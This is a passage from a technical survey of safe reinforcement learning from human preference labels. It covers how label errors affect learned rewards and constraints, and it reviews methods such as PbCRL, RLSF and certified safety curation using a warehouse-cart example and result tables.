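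This can be an advantage while the filter is on. Suppose the learned reward is a number w times the speed, and the annotators judge by the true values. With unlimited labels spread equally over all three pairs of speeds, the best fit is w ≈ −1, because 3 m/s loses nearly every comparison. This reward ranks 1 m/s above 2 m/s, so the filtered cart drives too slowly. With labels only on 1 and 2 m/s, the best fit is w = 1, and the cart drives at 2 m/s, the correct speed.

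But the second reward is highest at 3 m/s, a speed no annotator has judged. If somebody later removes the filter, the cart drives at 3 m/s and loses 6, even though every annotator judged correctly. A neural network could fit a more complicated curve, but its score for a speed missing from its data would still be a guess.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical case in which treatment decisions determine which patients have a known recovery outcome. Testing a model only on those patients can give a misleading estimate of its accuracy. In the study, experts estimated what would have happened to the other patients. The equivalent for the cart would be showing annotators simulated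 runs at 3 m/s, including one in which somebody steps out.

The missing data affect the policy as well as the reward. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that when the stored experience contains only a safety policy's actions, the network that estimates values learns little about other actions. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robot teams with a filter and a standard learning algorithm. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter also did badly without it.

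Their remedy is to use only the actions that the robots actually carried out when the policy learns from experience. They also train the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial situations where robots are close to each other or to an obstacle, which requires no real near-collisions. Policies trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, with each robot acting only on what it could sense nearby.

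Gadipudi and colleagues used a known reward, but the same idea could work for preference labels. A program could add comparisons that always rank permitted behaviour above forbidden behaviour, as Gerold and colleagues' labelling rules did for the penicillin reactor. These comparisons would give the learned reward some information about behaviour beyond the limit without taking any of the annotators' time.

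### Restricting the agent to behaviour its data covers

The bound also suggests a different kind of constraint, which excludes behaviour because the learned reward is unreliable there. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, PRC, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. PRC fits a reward to preference labels on pairs of recorded clips, then trains a policy on that reward while restricting its actions to a range supported by the data. Many other methods instead subtract a penalty when the policy departs from the data, but a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh the penalty.

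The 2024 version of the paper, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, describes tests on nine datasets from three simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had a million labelled pairs of 20-step clips. The table shows the total score across all nine datasets.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 730.5 |
| PRC | 669.6 |
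| Learned reward with a standard offline algorithm | 587.4 |
| Inverse preference learning, which fits no separate reward | 545.7 |
| Learned reward with a penalty for departing from the data | 530.2 |
| Learned reward with no restriction | 521.3 |
| Imitating the data | 439 |

PRC beat the penalty method on seven of the nine datasets and did worse on two of the three hopping datasets. In the training curves shown for PRC, the learned reward and the true reward moved together. With a penalty or no restriction, they sometimes moved in opposite directions, a sign of over-optimisation. The scores somewhat overstate every method's performance because they come from the best policy reached during training, which nobody could identify without access to the true reward.

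Buckman and colleagues' bound explains why the restriction helps. In the earlier example of 100 common and 100 rare behaviours, the agent almost always picked a rare one with an inflated score. Restricting it to the common behaviours raises the true value from 0 to 1, even though the learned reward is no more accurate.

Buckman and colleagues propose a more gradual alternative, which subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. In the same example, subtracting three standard deviations lowers the best common score from about 1.25 to 0.95 and the best rare score from about 2.5 to −0.5. At full strength, the subtraction removes the largest-overestimate term from their bound. The loss is then small if the data give a precise estimate of at least one good policy's value.

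Neither approach would stop the cart from driving at 3 m/s if the data contained many clips at that speed. The learned reward would look well supported there, even though the annotators' bias makes it wrong. A speed limit excludes 3 m/s however many clips there are, but it allows an odd, slow manoeuvre that nobody has judged, so a cart trained on recorded data could reasonably use both restrictions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a program drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels were less consistent on close pairs but had no shared bias, and the rate of additional errors did not vary.

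### Experiments on label errors with and without a constraint

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the rate of wrong preference labels both with and without a known hard constraint. The closest are these:

- Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, learned an objective from preferences and kept the original constraints. A program assigned patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities, which could not exceed their capacity. Simulated users compared only feasible plans. With up to 30% of the labels flipped, the benefit of learning from preferences faded only at high error rates. The solver still enforced every capacity limit, so wrong labels could make a plan less acceptable but not infeasible. The study did not use reinforcement learning, and it apparently did not test the same labels without the constraints.
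- *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that flipped preference labels lowered an agent's score but never broke its safety certificate. The certificate relied on separate labels that marked whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, so it did not involve a known physical limit.
- *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) added errors to labels for simulated four-legged robots, with no constraint. The performance of every preference-based method dropped as the error rate approached 50%. The paper also found that human labels for two pen-handling datasets contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing.
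- Li and colleagues, in their work on inferring constraints from preferences, varied the error rate from 0 to 30%, but the constraint itself came from the labels.
- Huang and colleagues tested skilled and unskilled drivers with and without a traffic model, but the drivers gave demonstrations, and the model's performance floor was not a hard constraint.

A simulator with a scripted teacher would be enough to fill this gap. Researchers could make the teacher's errors random or consistent, set their rate, and run each case with and without the filter. They could then calculate the loss directly from the true reward. The bound suggests that a filter would help most when annotators share a preference for something dangerous, and least when their errors concern only safe behaviour.

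## Constraints that are themselves learned from human labels

Wrong labels can weaken a constraint learned from them, unlike one that is known in advance. If annotators mark dangerous runs as acceptable, the agent learns that such runs are allowed, and stricter enforcement makes it follow the wrong limit more closely.

### Limits that nobody can write down

A formula gives the warehouse cart's stopping distance, but not how close the cart can pass to a person before it frightens them. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives a similar example from driving. Journey time is an easy reward to define, but a cost function for every aggressive lane change and risky overtaking manoeuvre would have to account for all nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Labels can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in the rules, such as a wobbling load.

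Random label noise matters more for a learned constraint than for a learned reward. With a learned reward, an agent choosing between two speeds needs only their ranking, which random label flips don't change if there are enough labels. With a learned constraint, the agent also needs to know where acceptable behaviour ends. If the constraint limits average cost, the sizes of the costs on either side of that threshold must also be accurate, and label flips change them.

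Bias in the labels can remove the limit. If annotators watch the cart in an empty aisle, they might mark runs at 3 m/s as unsafe only 5% of the time. On a logistic scale with zero as the limit, the learned cost of such a run is then ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, well below the limit. A Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero and the cart would drive at 3 m/s on every run. The negative costs could also offset real violations elsewhere, as very safe responses offset harmful ones in Peng and colleagues' language model.

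### A cost scale with a zero point

The most detailed recent method is preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), which Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. The agent is given the reward function but not the cost function or the budget. Annotators judge which of two runs is safer and also label each run as safe or unsafe. A neural network estimates the cost of each step, and Ĉ(A) is the discounted sum of these costs over run A. Lower costs are better, so the method swaps the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

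As in Safe RLHF, each safe or unsafe mark counts as a comparison with an imaginary case exactly at the limit. Here that case is a threshold trajectory, a run whose true cost equals the budget and whose learned cost is zero. The chance that annotators mark A as safe is then

P(A is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(A)))

The agent maximises its reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average learned cost at or below zero.

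### Why the standard model permits too much

In many control tasks, the true costs have a heavy tail: most runs have low costs and a few have very high ones. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others soon after. Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, which makes the average too low.

Suppose people tolerate a cart that spends an average of 20 seconds per run within a metre of somebody. The cart spends 10 seconds that close on an ordinary run and 70 on a run caught in a crowd. The crowded route is otherwise quicker, so the cart uses it as often as the constraint allows, which with the correct limit is one run in six.

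Annotators mark 97% of crowded runs and 27% of ordinary runs as unsafe. If the cost model learns only from these marks, the best-fitting costs are ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.5 for crowded runs and ln(0.27/0.73) = −1.0 for ordinary runs. Both have the correct sign, but the average cost stays below zero until 22% of runs are crowded. At that share, the cart is too close to people for an average of 23.3 seconds per run. In seconds, a crowded run is five times as far above the limit as an ordinary run is below it, but in learned cost it is only 3.5 times as far. Even a 200-second run could not raise the share of unsafe marks much above 97%.

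PbCRL corrects for this with a dead zone, δ. The loss for a run marked unsafe changes from −log σ(Ĉ) to

−log σ(Ĉ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function. An unsafe run now needs a cost of δ to reach the loss that it previously had at zero. In the example, δ = 1 raises the cost of crowded runs to about 4.5. It also raises the cost of ordinary runs to −0.8, because some of them carry unsafe marks. The cart may then take the crowded route on 15% of runs, which gives an average of 18.9 seconds.

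Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same step size, the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher cost after each training step. The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number, although a neural network adjusts many at once. It also doesn't show that the costs rise by the right amount.

The method therefore adjusts δ during training. It learns first from 18,000 labelled queries on recorded runs, then from 2,000 on runs by the current policy. In the second stage, it compares the share of runs whose learned cost is above zero to the share that annotators mark unsafe, and changes δ to bring the two shares closer.

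The loss also has a term that encourages the model to assign more varied costs, since the policy learns little from costs that are nearly equal. On Goal, a navigation task, removing this term lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7. Making it ten times stronger destabilised training and lowered the return to 6.5.

### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Three tasks each required a different robot to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, an agent had to reach a target (Goal), push an object to it (Push) or press the right button (Button) without hitting obstacles. A program computed the labels from the true costs. The table gives each method's true cost per episode after training, averaged over five training runs.

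| Task | Budget | True cost function known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

The standard model exceeded the budget on five of the six tasks, by 35% on Goal. Its average learned cost on Goal was 0.12, almost exactly at the supposed limit, so the training figures would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy would not have revealed it either, since on Button the standard model was more accurate than PbCRL (82% versus 80%), but its policy had a higher cost (50.8 versus 37.5).

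PbCRL stayed within every budget. On Goal its return was 23.4, compared with 23.5 for an agent that knew the true cost function. The gap was larger on Push, where PbCRL's return was 3.2 and the other agent's was 4.8. PbCRL also stayed within a limit of 0.1 on two simulated driving tasks, with costs of 0.07 and 0.08.

These results depend on the size of the dead zone. On Goal, an initial δ of 0.1 left the cost at 27.5, while an initial δ of 2 reduced it to 16.5 and lowered the return slightly. The experimenters could check each setting against the true costs, but a designer with only human labels would have to trust the automatic adjustment.

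### What random errors do to the limit

Li and colleagues also added noise to the preference labels. They measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which is roughly how far one would have to shift to match the other. Block is a driving task with a blocked road.

| Label noise | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, standard | Block, PbCRL | Block, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
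| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, 10% noise more than doubled PbCRL's distance, bringing it nearly to that of the standard model with perfect labels. At 30% noise, PbCRL no longer had an advantage. The paper describes the method as resilient under moderate noise, but its conclusion lists noise-free, consistent feedback as an assumption, which is the safer description to rely on.

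The noise test results omit the policies' true costs, and the distance is a poor substitute because it does not show whether a policy is over or under budget. With perfect labels on Goal, a distance of 42.7 corresponded to a policy 35% over budget, while RLSF's distance of 68.1 corresponded to one 59% under. On Block, the standard model and PbCRL had almost the same distance without noise, but only the standard model exceeded its limit.

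The cart example suggests that noise can raise or lower the learned limit. The next table shows how long the cart would spend too close to people per run if random errors reversed some of the marks, assuming unlimited labels and a fixed dead zone. The true limit is still 20 seconds.

| Marks reversed | Standard model | Dead zone of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.3 s | 18.9 s |
| 10% | 27.0 s | 18.9 s |
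| 20% | 28.4 s | 16.2 s |
| 30% | 29.2 s | No policy meets the learned limit |

In the standard model, reversed marks shrink the high cost of crowded runs more than the small negative cost of ordinary ones, which loosens the limit. With a dead zone, each mistaken unsafe mark on an ordinary run pulls that run's cost towards a value above δ. When 30% of marks are reversed, even ordinary runs have a cost just above zero, so the cart can't satisfy the constraint.

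Adjusting δ to match the annotators' marks does not solve this. If 5% of runs break the limit and annotators accidentally reverse 10% of the marks, 14% of runs are marked unsafe, and matching that figure makes the constraint too strict. If annotators instead miss half of the runs that break the limit, only 2.5% are marked unsafe, and matching that figure makes the constraint too loose.

### When learned costs are too high

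RLSF, a 2024 method from Chirra and colleagues, tends to be cautious. It assumes a known budget and tries to learn which steps are unsafe. An evaluator watches a run in segments and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every step in the segment gets the same label, and a classifier treats a kind of step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

This can classify harmless steps as unsafe. Suppose the cart passes a loading bay shortly before a busy door, and 60% of the segments that include the bay also include a near miss at the door. RLSF would then count driving past the bay as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that with correct marks and enough data on every state, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost.

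With enough data, this rule is more robust to random labeling errors than a model that depends on the size of each cost. If errors flip 20% of the labels, a step with 60% unsafe labels ends up with 56%, and one with 40% ends up with 44%, so both stay on the same side of one half. But if evaluators miss a danger more than half the time, the learned cost leaves it out and the guarantee no longer holds.

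Excessive caution can greatly reduce return. In Li and colleagues' comparison, RLSF had a return of 5.8 on Goal, about a quarter of that of the agent with the true cost function, and a negative return on Button. They attribute this to labels that each covered a long stretch of behaviour. In Chirra and colleagues' own experiments on Goal, with a cost budget of 40 and a label on every step, RLSF had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, while the best run with the true cost function had a return of 26.2. The low returns in Li and colleagues' comparison therefore reflect the coarse labels more than the method.

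Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but take more of the evaluator's time. Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the budget by a constant to compensate, which improved performance on a simulated car task. This is safe only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance. Their simulated evaluator made no mistakes, and they list noisy human feedback as a limitation.

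### Asking how bad, and why

Both problems arise partly because a choice or a mark contains so little information. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask people to sort runs into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to say roughly how large the gaps between groups are. Their formula requires a better run to win by a margin m:

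P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(r(A) − r(B)) − m)))

Here r is the average reward per step, including penalties for violations, and β sets how consistent the choices are. The margin works much like PbCRL's dead zone, but it comes from a person's judgement of severity. The algorithm takes the task reward as given and searches for the features that carry a penalty and the size of each penalty.

In a simulated navigation task with true penalties of 10 and 100 for two forbidden regions, the method identified both regions without margins but needed them to learn how much worse the second region was. On HalfCheetah, where the robot was not supposed to go beyond position 8, it used 100 good and 100 bad runs to locate the boundary with a mean squared error of 0.07. A method that learned from unranked demonstrations had an error of 70.

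Sorting is efficient, since three groups of 60 runs yield 10,800 comparisons, but it also multiplies mistakes. If someone files one good run under "very bad", the algorithm receives 119 misleading comparisons. These all come from the same mistake, so they don't average out as independent errors would.

Another way to learn about severity is to ask for reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let annotators say that they rejected a clip because it was unsafe. In their example weights, the target probability is 100% for a preference based on safety and 75% for any other preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% target is met when the scores differ by 1.1, while a 100% target keeps pushing them apart. With several kinds of danger, the most serious one sets the target, so hitting another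 car can count for more than driving on grass.

Their proof shows that safety reasons have a stronger effect on the reward model when it scores two clips about equally. With the example weights, the effect is twice as strong. This does not guarantee a safe policy, and mistaken safety reasons are amplified just as much. A target of 95% would allow for some mistakes. The method also records a tie when both clips are unsafe for the same single reason, which discards any difference in severity, as the labelling rules for the penicillin reactor did.

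Its best feature may be how it finds dangerous clips. A person first drives for a few minutes in a simulator learned from recordings and deliberately enters unsafe states. Annotators can then judge crashes that are too rare or too harmful to wait for in reality, provided the recordings include enough failures to simulate them. In experiments with real users on a car-racing game, safety reasons could significantly improve safety, but sometimes performance or another aspect of safety got worse.

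### Training the policy without a cost model

Some methods skip the cost model, so its errors cannot build up before policy training starts. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, which uses preferences about task performance and a safe or unsafe label on each segment. PreSa trains the policy to make safe segments more likely than a reference policy does, and unsafe ones less likely. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a minimum average probability of classifying segments correctly as safe or unsafe.

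PreSa's constraint measures agreement with the annotators. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the required agreement is 95%, a policy that classifies every segment correctly matches only 90% of the labels. The multiplier will rise until the policy also reproduces some of the mistakes. Even so, in driving tasks with real human feedback, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF.

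*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already performs well and fine-tunes it with 100 safe and 20 unsafe recorded runs. For each recorded action, the algorithm draws an alternative from the current policy. It assumes the recorded action is the better of the two if it came from a safe run, and the worse if it came from an unsafe run.

That assumption is often wrong. Verma and colleagues measured the share of contradictory labels, which fell during fine-tuning from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% on Walker2d. The method still met the average cost limit on 11 of 12 tasks. Much of this success is probably due to a second part of the loss, which trains the policy to imitate the safe runs, since performance collapsed without it. The results show that the method tolerates noise in comparisons the algorithm generates, but not whether it tolerates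 mistakes people make when sorting runs into safe and unsafe. With only 20 unsafe runs, one sorting mistake affects 5% of them. Verma and colleagues leave erroneous feedback to future work.

### People with different aims and the same fears

Annotators may disagree about what a robot should do but agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. They prove that a single reward learned from everyone's comparisons ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if

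K > 2L × (largest personal reward per step)

where L is the length of a run. For 50-step clips and personal rewards of at most 1 per step, K has to exceed 100. One unsafe step must matter more to every annotator than anything else that could happen in the clip. Many people feel that way about a collision, but probably not about a cart that passes slightly too close.

Pooling labels also mixes the majority's aims into the reward. When one group supplied ten times as many labels as each of the others, the learned reward favoured that group's goals even on tasks that required something else. Lin and Brown therefore have a neural network infer each annotator's aim and learn a set of skills that suit the different aims. A controller for a new task may choose only from these skills. Across six simulated environments, the two versions of this method had 2–3% of the safety cost of agents that pursued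 the task reward alone, and slightly over 90% of the task performance of agents with access to the true safety signal.

Labels about safety alone did better still, reducing cost to 1% of the unconstrained level with no loss of performance on average. Asking about safety separately seems the simpler solution when designers can do so.

In a test with randomly flipped labels, the safety cost rose while task performance hardly changed. A designer who monitored only task performance would not notice that the robot's learned constraints were getting worse.

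### Choosing labels and the direction of error

The methods differ a good deal in what they ask of people, and few of their tests include realistic mistakes.

| Method | What people provide | Label errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| PbCRL | Safety comparisons and safe/unsafe marks | Up to 30% noise, without the effect on policy cost |
| RLSF | Safe/unsafe marks on segments | None |
| Bayesian inference with margins | Ranked groups of runs and the relative gaps between them | Margins set from the true rewards |
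| PreSa | Performance preferences and safe/unsafe marks | Real feedback with an unknown error rate |
| PREFINE | A few safe and unsafe runs | Noise only in comparisons the algorithm generated |
| Skills from a crowd | Comparisons grouped by annotator | Random flips, which raised safety cost |
| Justifications | Comparisons with reasons | Real feedback with an unknown error rate |

Setting the cost too low permits danger, while setting it too high wastes performance, and these mistakes are rarely equally bad. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as forbidding something harmless, it makes sense to forbid any action with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being unsafe. RLSF's cut-off of one half would suit a case where both mistakes were equally bad.

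Noise makes such caution harder to apply. If random errors flip 10% of the labels, a perfectly safe action is labeled unsafe 10% of the time, so a rule that forbids any action labeled unsafe more than 5% of the time would forbid everything. The equivalent cut-off with this noise is about 14%. Telling 14% from 10% with any confidence takes roughly 250 labels on the same kind of action, and the calculation works only if designers know the flip rate. Statistical certificates can account for having a limited number of labels, but they also need assumptions about the errors.

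Engineers have no reason to take this risk for limits they can calculate. They can add a learned constraint to the known ones so that it can forbid further actions but never permit one that the filter rejects. If the learned cost for crowding people is too low, the cart will annoy them by passing too close, but it will still be able to stop.

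## Safety guarantees that allow for noisy labels

A constraint learned from labels inherits their errors, but designers can choose which labels it depends on. Several recent methods improve the agent with plentiful, noisy comparisons and use a smaller, separate set of evidence to decide whether it counts as safe. This safety test has a stated probability of error and can reject the agent. Bad comparisons make a useful result less likely without making a false guarantee more likely. The guarantee still depends on the separate evidence, and it usually covers an average or a share of runs, whereas a hard constraint covers every step.

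### Selecting training data with a certificate

*Certified Safety Curation* applies this idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Each run has a total cost, and a run is unsafe if its cost exceeds a budget. The method has five steps:

1. A labeller compares short segments and says which is safer. Neural networks learn a safety score for each state from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
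2. Each recorded run gets the average score of its states.
3. The labeller examines 200 runs drawn at random and says only whether each one exceeded the budget.
4. A statistical test checks how many of the highest-scoring runs the method can keep. It starts with the top 15%, moves towards the top 70%, and stops at the first failure.
5. A policy learns to imitate the runs in the largest selection that passed. If none passed, the method keeps a cautiously chosen selection and reports that it has no certificate.

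The method keeps or discards whole runs because imitating individual actions can lose the pattern that made a run safe. Suppose one recorded run in five comes from a driver who is careful at every step. The other drivers are careful at 70% of steps, and nothing in the state shows who is driving. Across all the recordings, 76% of actions are careful, so a policy that imitates them gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 0.4% of the time. A policy that imitates only the flawless runs is careful at every step.

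The certificate's two settings are α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe runs in the selection, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of issuing a false certificate. The main experiments use α = 25% and δ = 10%.

### The test with small numbers

Suppose a warehouse has 80 recorded cart runs and an inspector labels 32 of them, drawn at random. The 20 highest-scoring runs include eight labelled ones, and all eight are safe. With α at 25%, the selection may contain five unsafe runs but not six. If it did contain six, the chance that eight randomly chosen runs would include none of them is

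C(14, 8) / C(20, 8) = 3,003 / 125,970 = 2.4%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is below δ, so the selection passes. This is a hypergeometric test, named after the distribution that describes drawing from a finite set without putting anything back. If one of the eight had been unsafe, the chance of seeing one or none would have been 19%, and the selection would have failed.

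The method then tries larger selections:

| Runs kept | Unsafe runs that would break the limit | Labelled runs | Labelled unsafe | Chance of so few | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2.4% | Pass |
| 28 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 7.7% | Pass |
| 36 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 39% | Fail |

The policy therefore learns from 28 runs. The third selection fails even though only 21% of its labelled runs are unsafe, because 14 labels are too few to rule out a true share above 25%.

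Testing several selections would normally increase the chance of a false certificate, but the fixed order prevents this. The method can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first selection that really contains too many unsafe runs, and the chance of that is at most δ.

### Twelve safe policies and four certificates

*Certified Safety Curation* tested its policies on 15 simulated walking and navigation tasks, and they kept their average cost within the budget on 12. Policies that imitated every recording did so on two. Imitating only the truly safe recordings also succeeded on 12 tasks, but requires a safety label on every recording.

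Only four of the 12 successes came with a certificate. The other eight used the fallback selection, so the evidence for them is the measured cost of the policy. One reason so few were certified is that the test counts a run with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, although many such runs would hardly affect the average. Another is that the strictest selection contains only about 30 of the 200 labelled runs and passes only if at most four of them are unsafe.

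More labels make a certificate more likely if the selection is clean enough. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, 200 labels produce a certificate about two-thirds of the time, and about 360 labels raise that to 90%. If even the cleanest selection is more than 25% unsafe, extra labels only confirm that the method should not issue a certificate.

The 10% limit applies to the chance that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is false. It does not apply to the share of issued certificates that are false, which can be much higher, as repeated draws of 200 labels showed:

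| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

On PointGoal2, the method correctly withholds a certificate 95% of the time, and every certificate it issues is false. Designers who draw a new sample after each failure can therefore eventually get a false certificate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing one, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

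The comparisons improved safety only slightly. A classifier trained only on the 200 safety labels kept 11 tasks within budget, one fewer than the full method. The main benefit of training on comparisons is that the safety labels can then be reserved for the certificate, as an independent test of the selection.

### Safe data can still produce an unsafe policy

The certificate applies to the training data and does not guarantee that the policy is safe. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even a policy trained only on safe runs can be unsafe, because small mistakes in imitation can lead the agent into situations the recordings do not cover.

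A certified policy may still not be useful. On a simulated drone task from a second benchmark, policies trained with the method had zero cost, but their reward fell to 42, compared with 383 for imitating all the data.

Designers have to run a policy to get a guarantee about it. *Certified Safety Curation* also tests each finished policy on 2,000 new runs per training seed. On ten of the 15 tasks, these tests showed with 90% confidence for each policy that its average cost was within budget. A separate calculation pooled 100 test runs from each of five policies per task to set an upper limit on the chance that a run exceeds its budget. This limit averaged 22% over the tasks. It was 24% even for policies trained on all the truly safe recordings, because a policy's average cost can be within budget even when many of its runs exceed it.

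The certificate for the data is available before anyone runs the policy, and other learning methods can use the same selection. Constrained Decision Transformer, a method that learns from recordings with a cost for every step, exceeded its budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks. When retrained on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 training runs across those two tasks and two walking tasks. At the looser setting of α = 40%, at least one selection led it to exceed the budget on each navigation task.

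### Wrong comparisons and wrong safety labels

Flipping up to 30% of the comparisons made the selections worse but did not invalidate the certificate. The share of selected runs that were safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer. The highest rate of false certificates was 10%, reached in one case. Concentrating the errors on close comparisons did not invalidate the certificate either.

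The test is valid however bad the scores are, because the method fixes them before drawing the 200 runs. This holds for bias in the preference labels as well as random noise. If every annotator preferred the warehouse cart at 3 m/s, the fast runs would get the highest scores. An inspector who labels safety correctly would mark those runs unsafe, and the method would almost always refuse.

Errors in the safety labels are a different matter, because the test treats those labels as the truth. What it limits is the share of runs that the inspector would mark unsafe. The next table shows the chance of passing the first test with 30 labelled runs from a large selection:

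| Selected runs | Inspector's errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% unsafe | None | 82% |
| 10% unsafe | Reverses 10% of labels at random | 35% |
| 40% unsafe | None | 0.2% |
| 40% unsafe | Misses half of the unsafe runs | 26% |
| All at 3 m/s | Marks only 5% as unsafe | 98% |

Randomly reversed labels make the test stricter, because a mostly safe selection has more safe labels to reverse than unsafe ones. But the test becomes unreliable when inspectors miss dangers. If an inspector misses half the unsafe runs, a selection in which half the runs are unsafe can pass. If the inspector judges the cart in an empty aisle, almost any set of runs at 3 m/s will pass.

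In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied all the labels, so the 200 safety labels were always correct. In real use, the money saved on comparisons would be well spent on these 200 labels. Instruments could supply some of them, for example by recording whether the cart ever exceeded its safe stopping distance.

### Keeping every policy feasible during training

With certified curation, the agent learns from old recordings, so it takes no risks while learning. An agent that learns by acting might run many infeasible policies before reaching a feasible one, as agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier often do. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log-barrier method meant to keep every policy feasible, including the slightly altered ones the agent tries while looking for improvements.

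The method maximises

V_r(θ) + η Σᵢ log(V_gᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, V_r is its average reward, V_gᵢ is its average score on safety requirement i, and bᵢ is the lowest acceptable score. The safety margin is V_gᵢ − bᵢ. Its logarithm falls toward negative infinity as the margin approaches zero, and the weight on a change in the margin is η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, this weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the push away from bᵢ gets stronger as the policy's score approaches it.

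Training has to start from a policy known to satisfy every requirement with some room to spare. For the cart, that could be driving at 1 m/s. Each round then has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and several evaluators say whether each run is acceptable. The method converts the share of positive answers into a margin by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula, so 73% gives a margin of 1. It averages the margins over all the runs and subtracts an allowance for error.
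2. The agent changes its parameters slightly in many random directions. Evaluators compare runs of the changed and unchanged policies, which shows how each change affects reward and safety. Both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, so fewer of the differences between them are due to chance.
3. The policy moves in the direction that most improves the formula above, but only far enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

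Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough evaluators and runs, every policy the agent runs during T rounds is feasible with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the chance of a serious estimation error in one round. For this bound to limit the overall risk to 5% over 2,000 rounds, δ can be at most 0.0025%. The proof also assumes that whenever the policy is near a limit, some change to it would improve all the nearly violated requirements at once.

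Two tests compared the method with one that uses a multiplier. The first was a small artificial problem with three safety requirements. In the second, a language model with eight trainable parameters learned from simulated human judgements.

| Test | Multiplier: infeasible policies | Log barrier: infeasible policies | Result for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, less noise | 66.6% | 0% | Multiplier closer to the optimum |
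| Artificial problem, more noise | 68.9% | 0% | Multiplier closer to the optimum |
| Language model | 43.5% | 0% | Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.94 with the multiplier and to 2.74 with the log barrier |

The log barrier method traded some reward for safety throughout training. Part of the multiplier method's higher reward came from policies that violated the constraints, but the policies that satisfied them still averaged 2.86 for helpfulness in the language model test.

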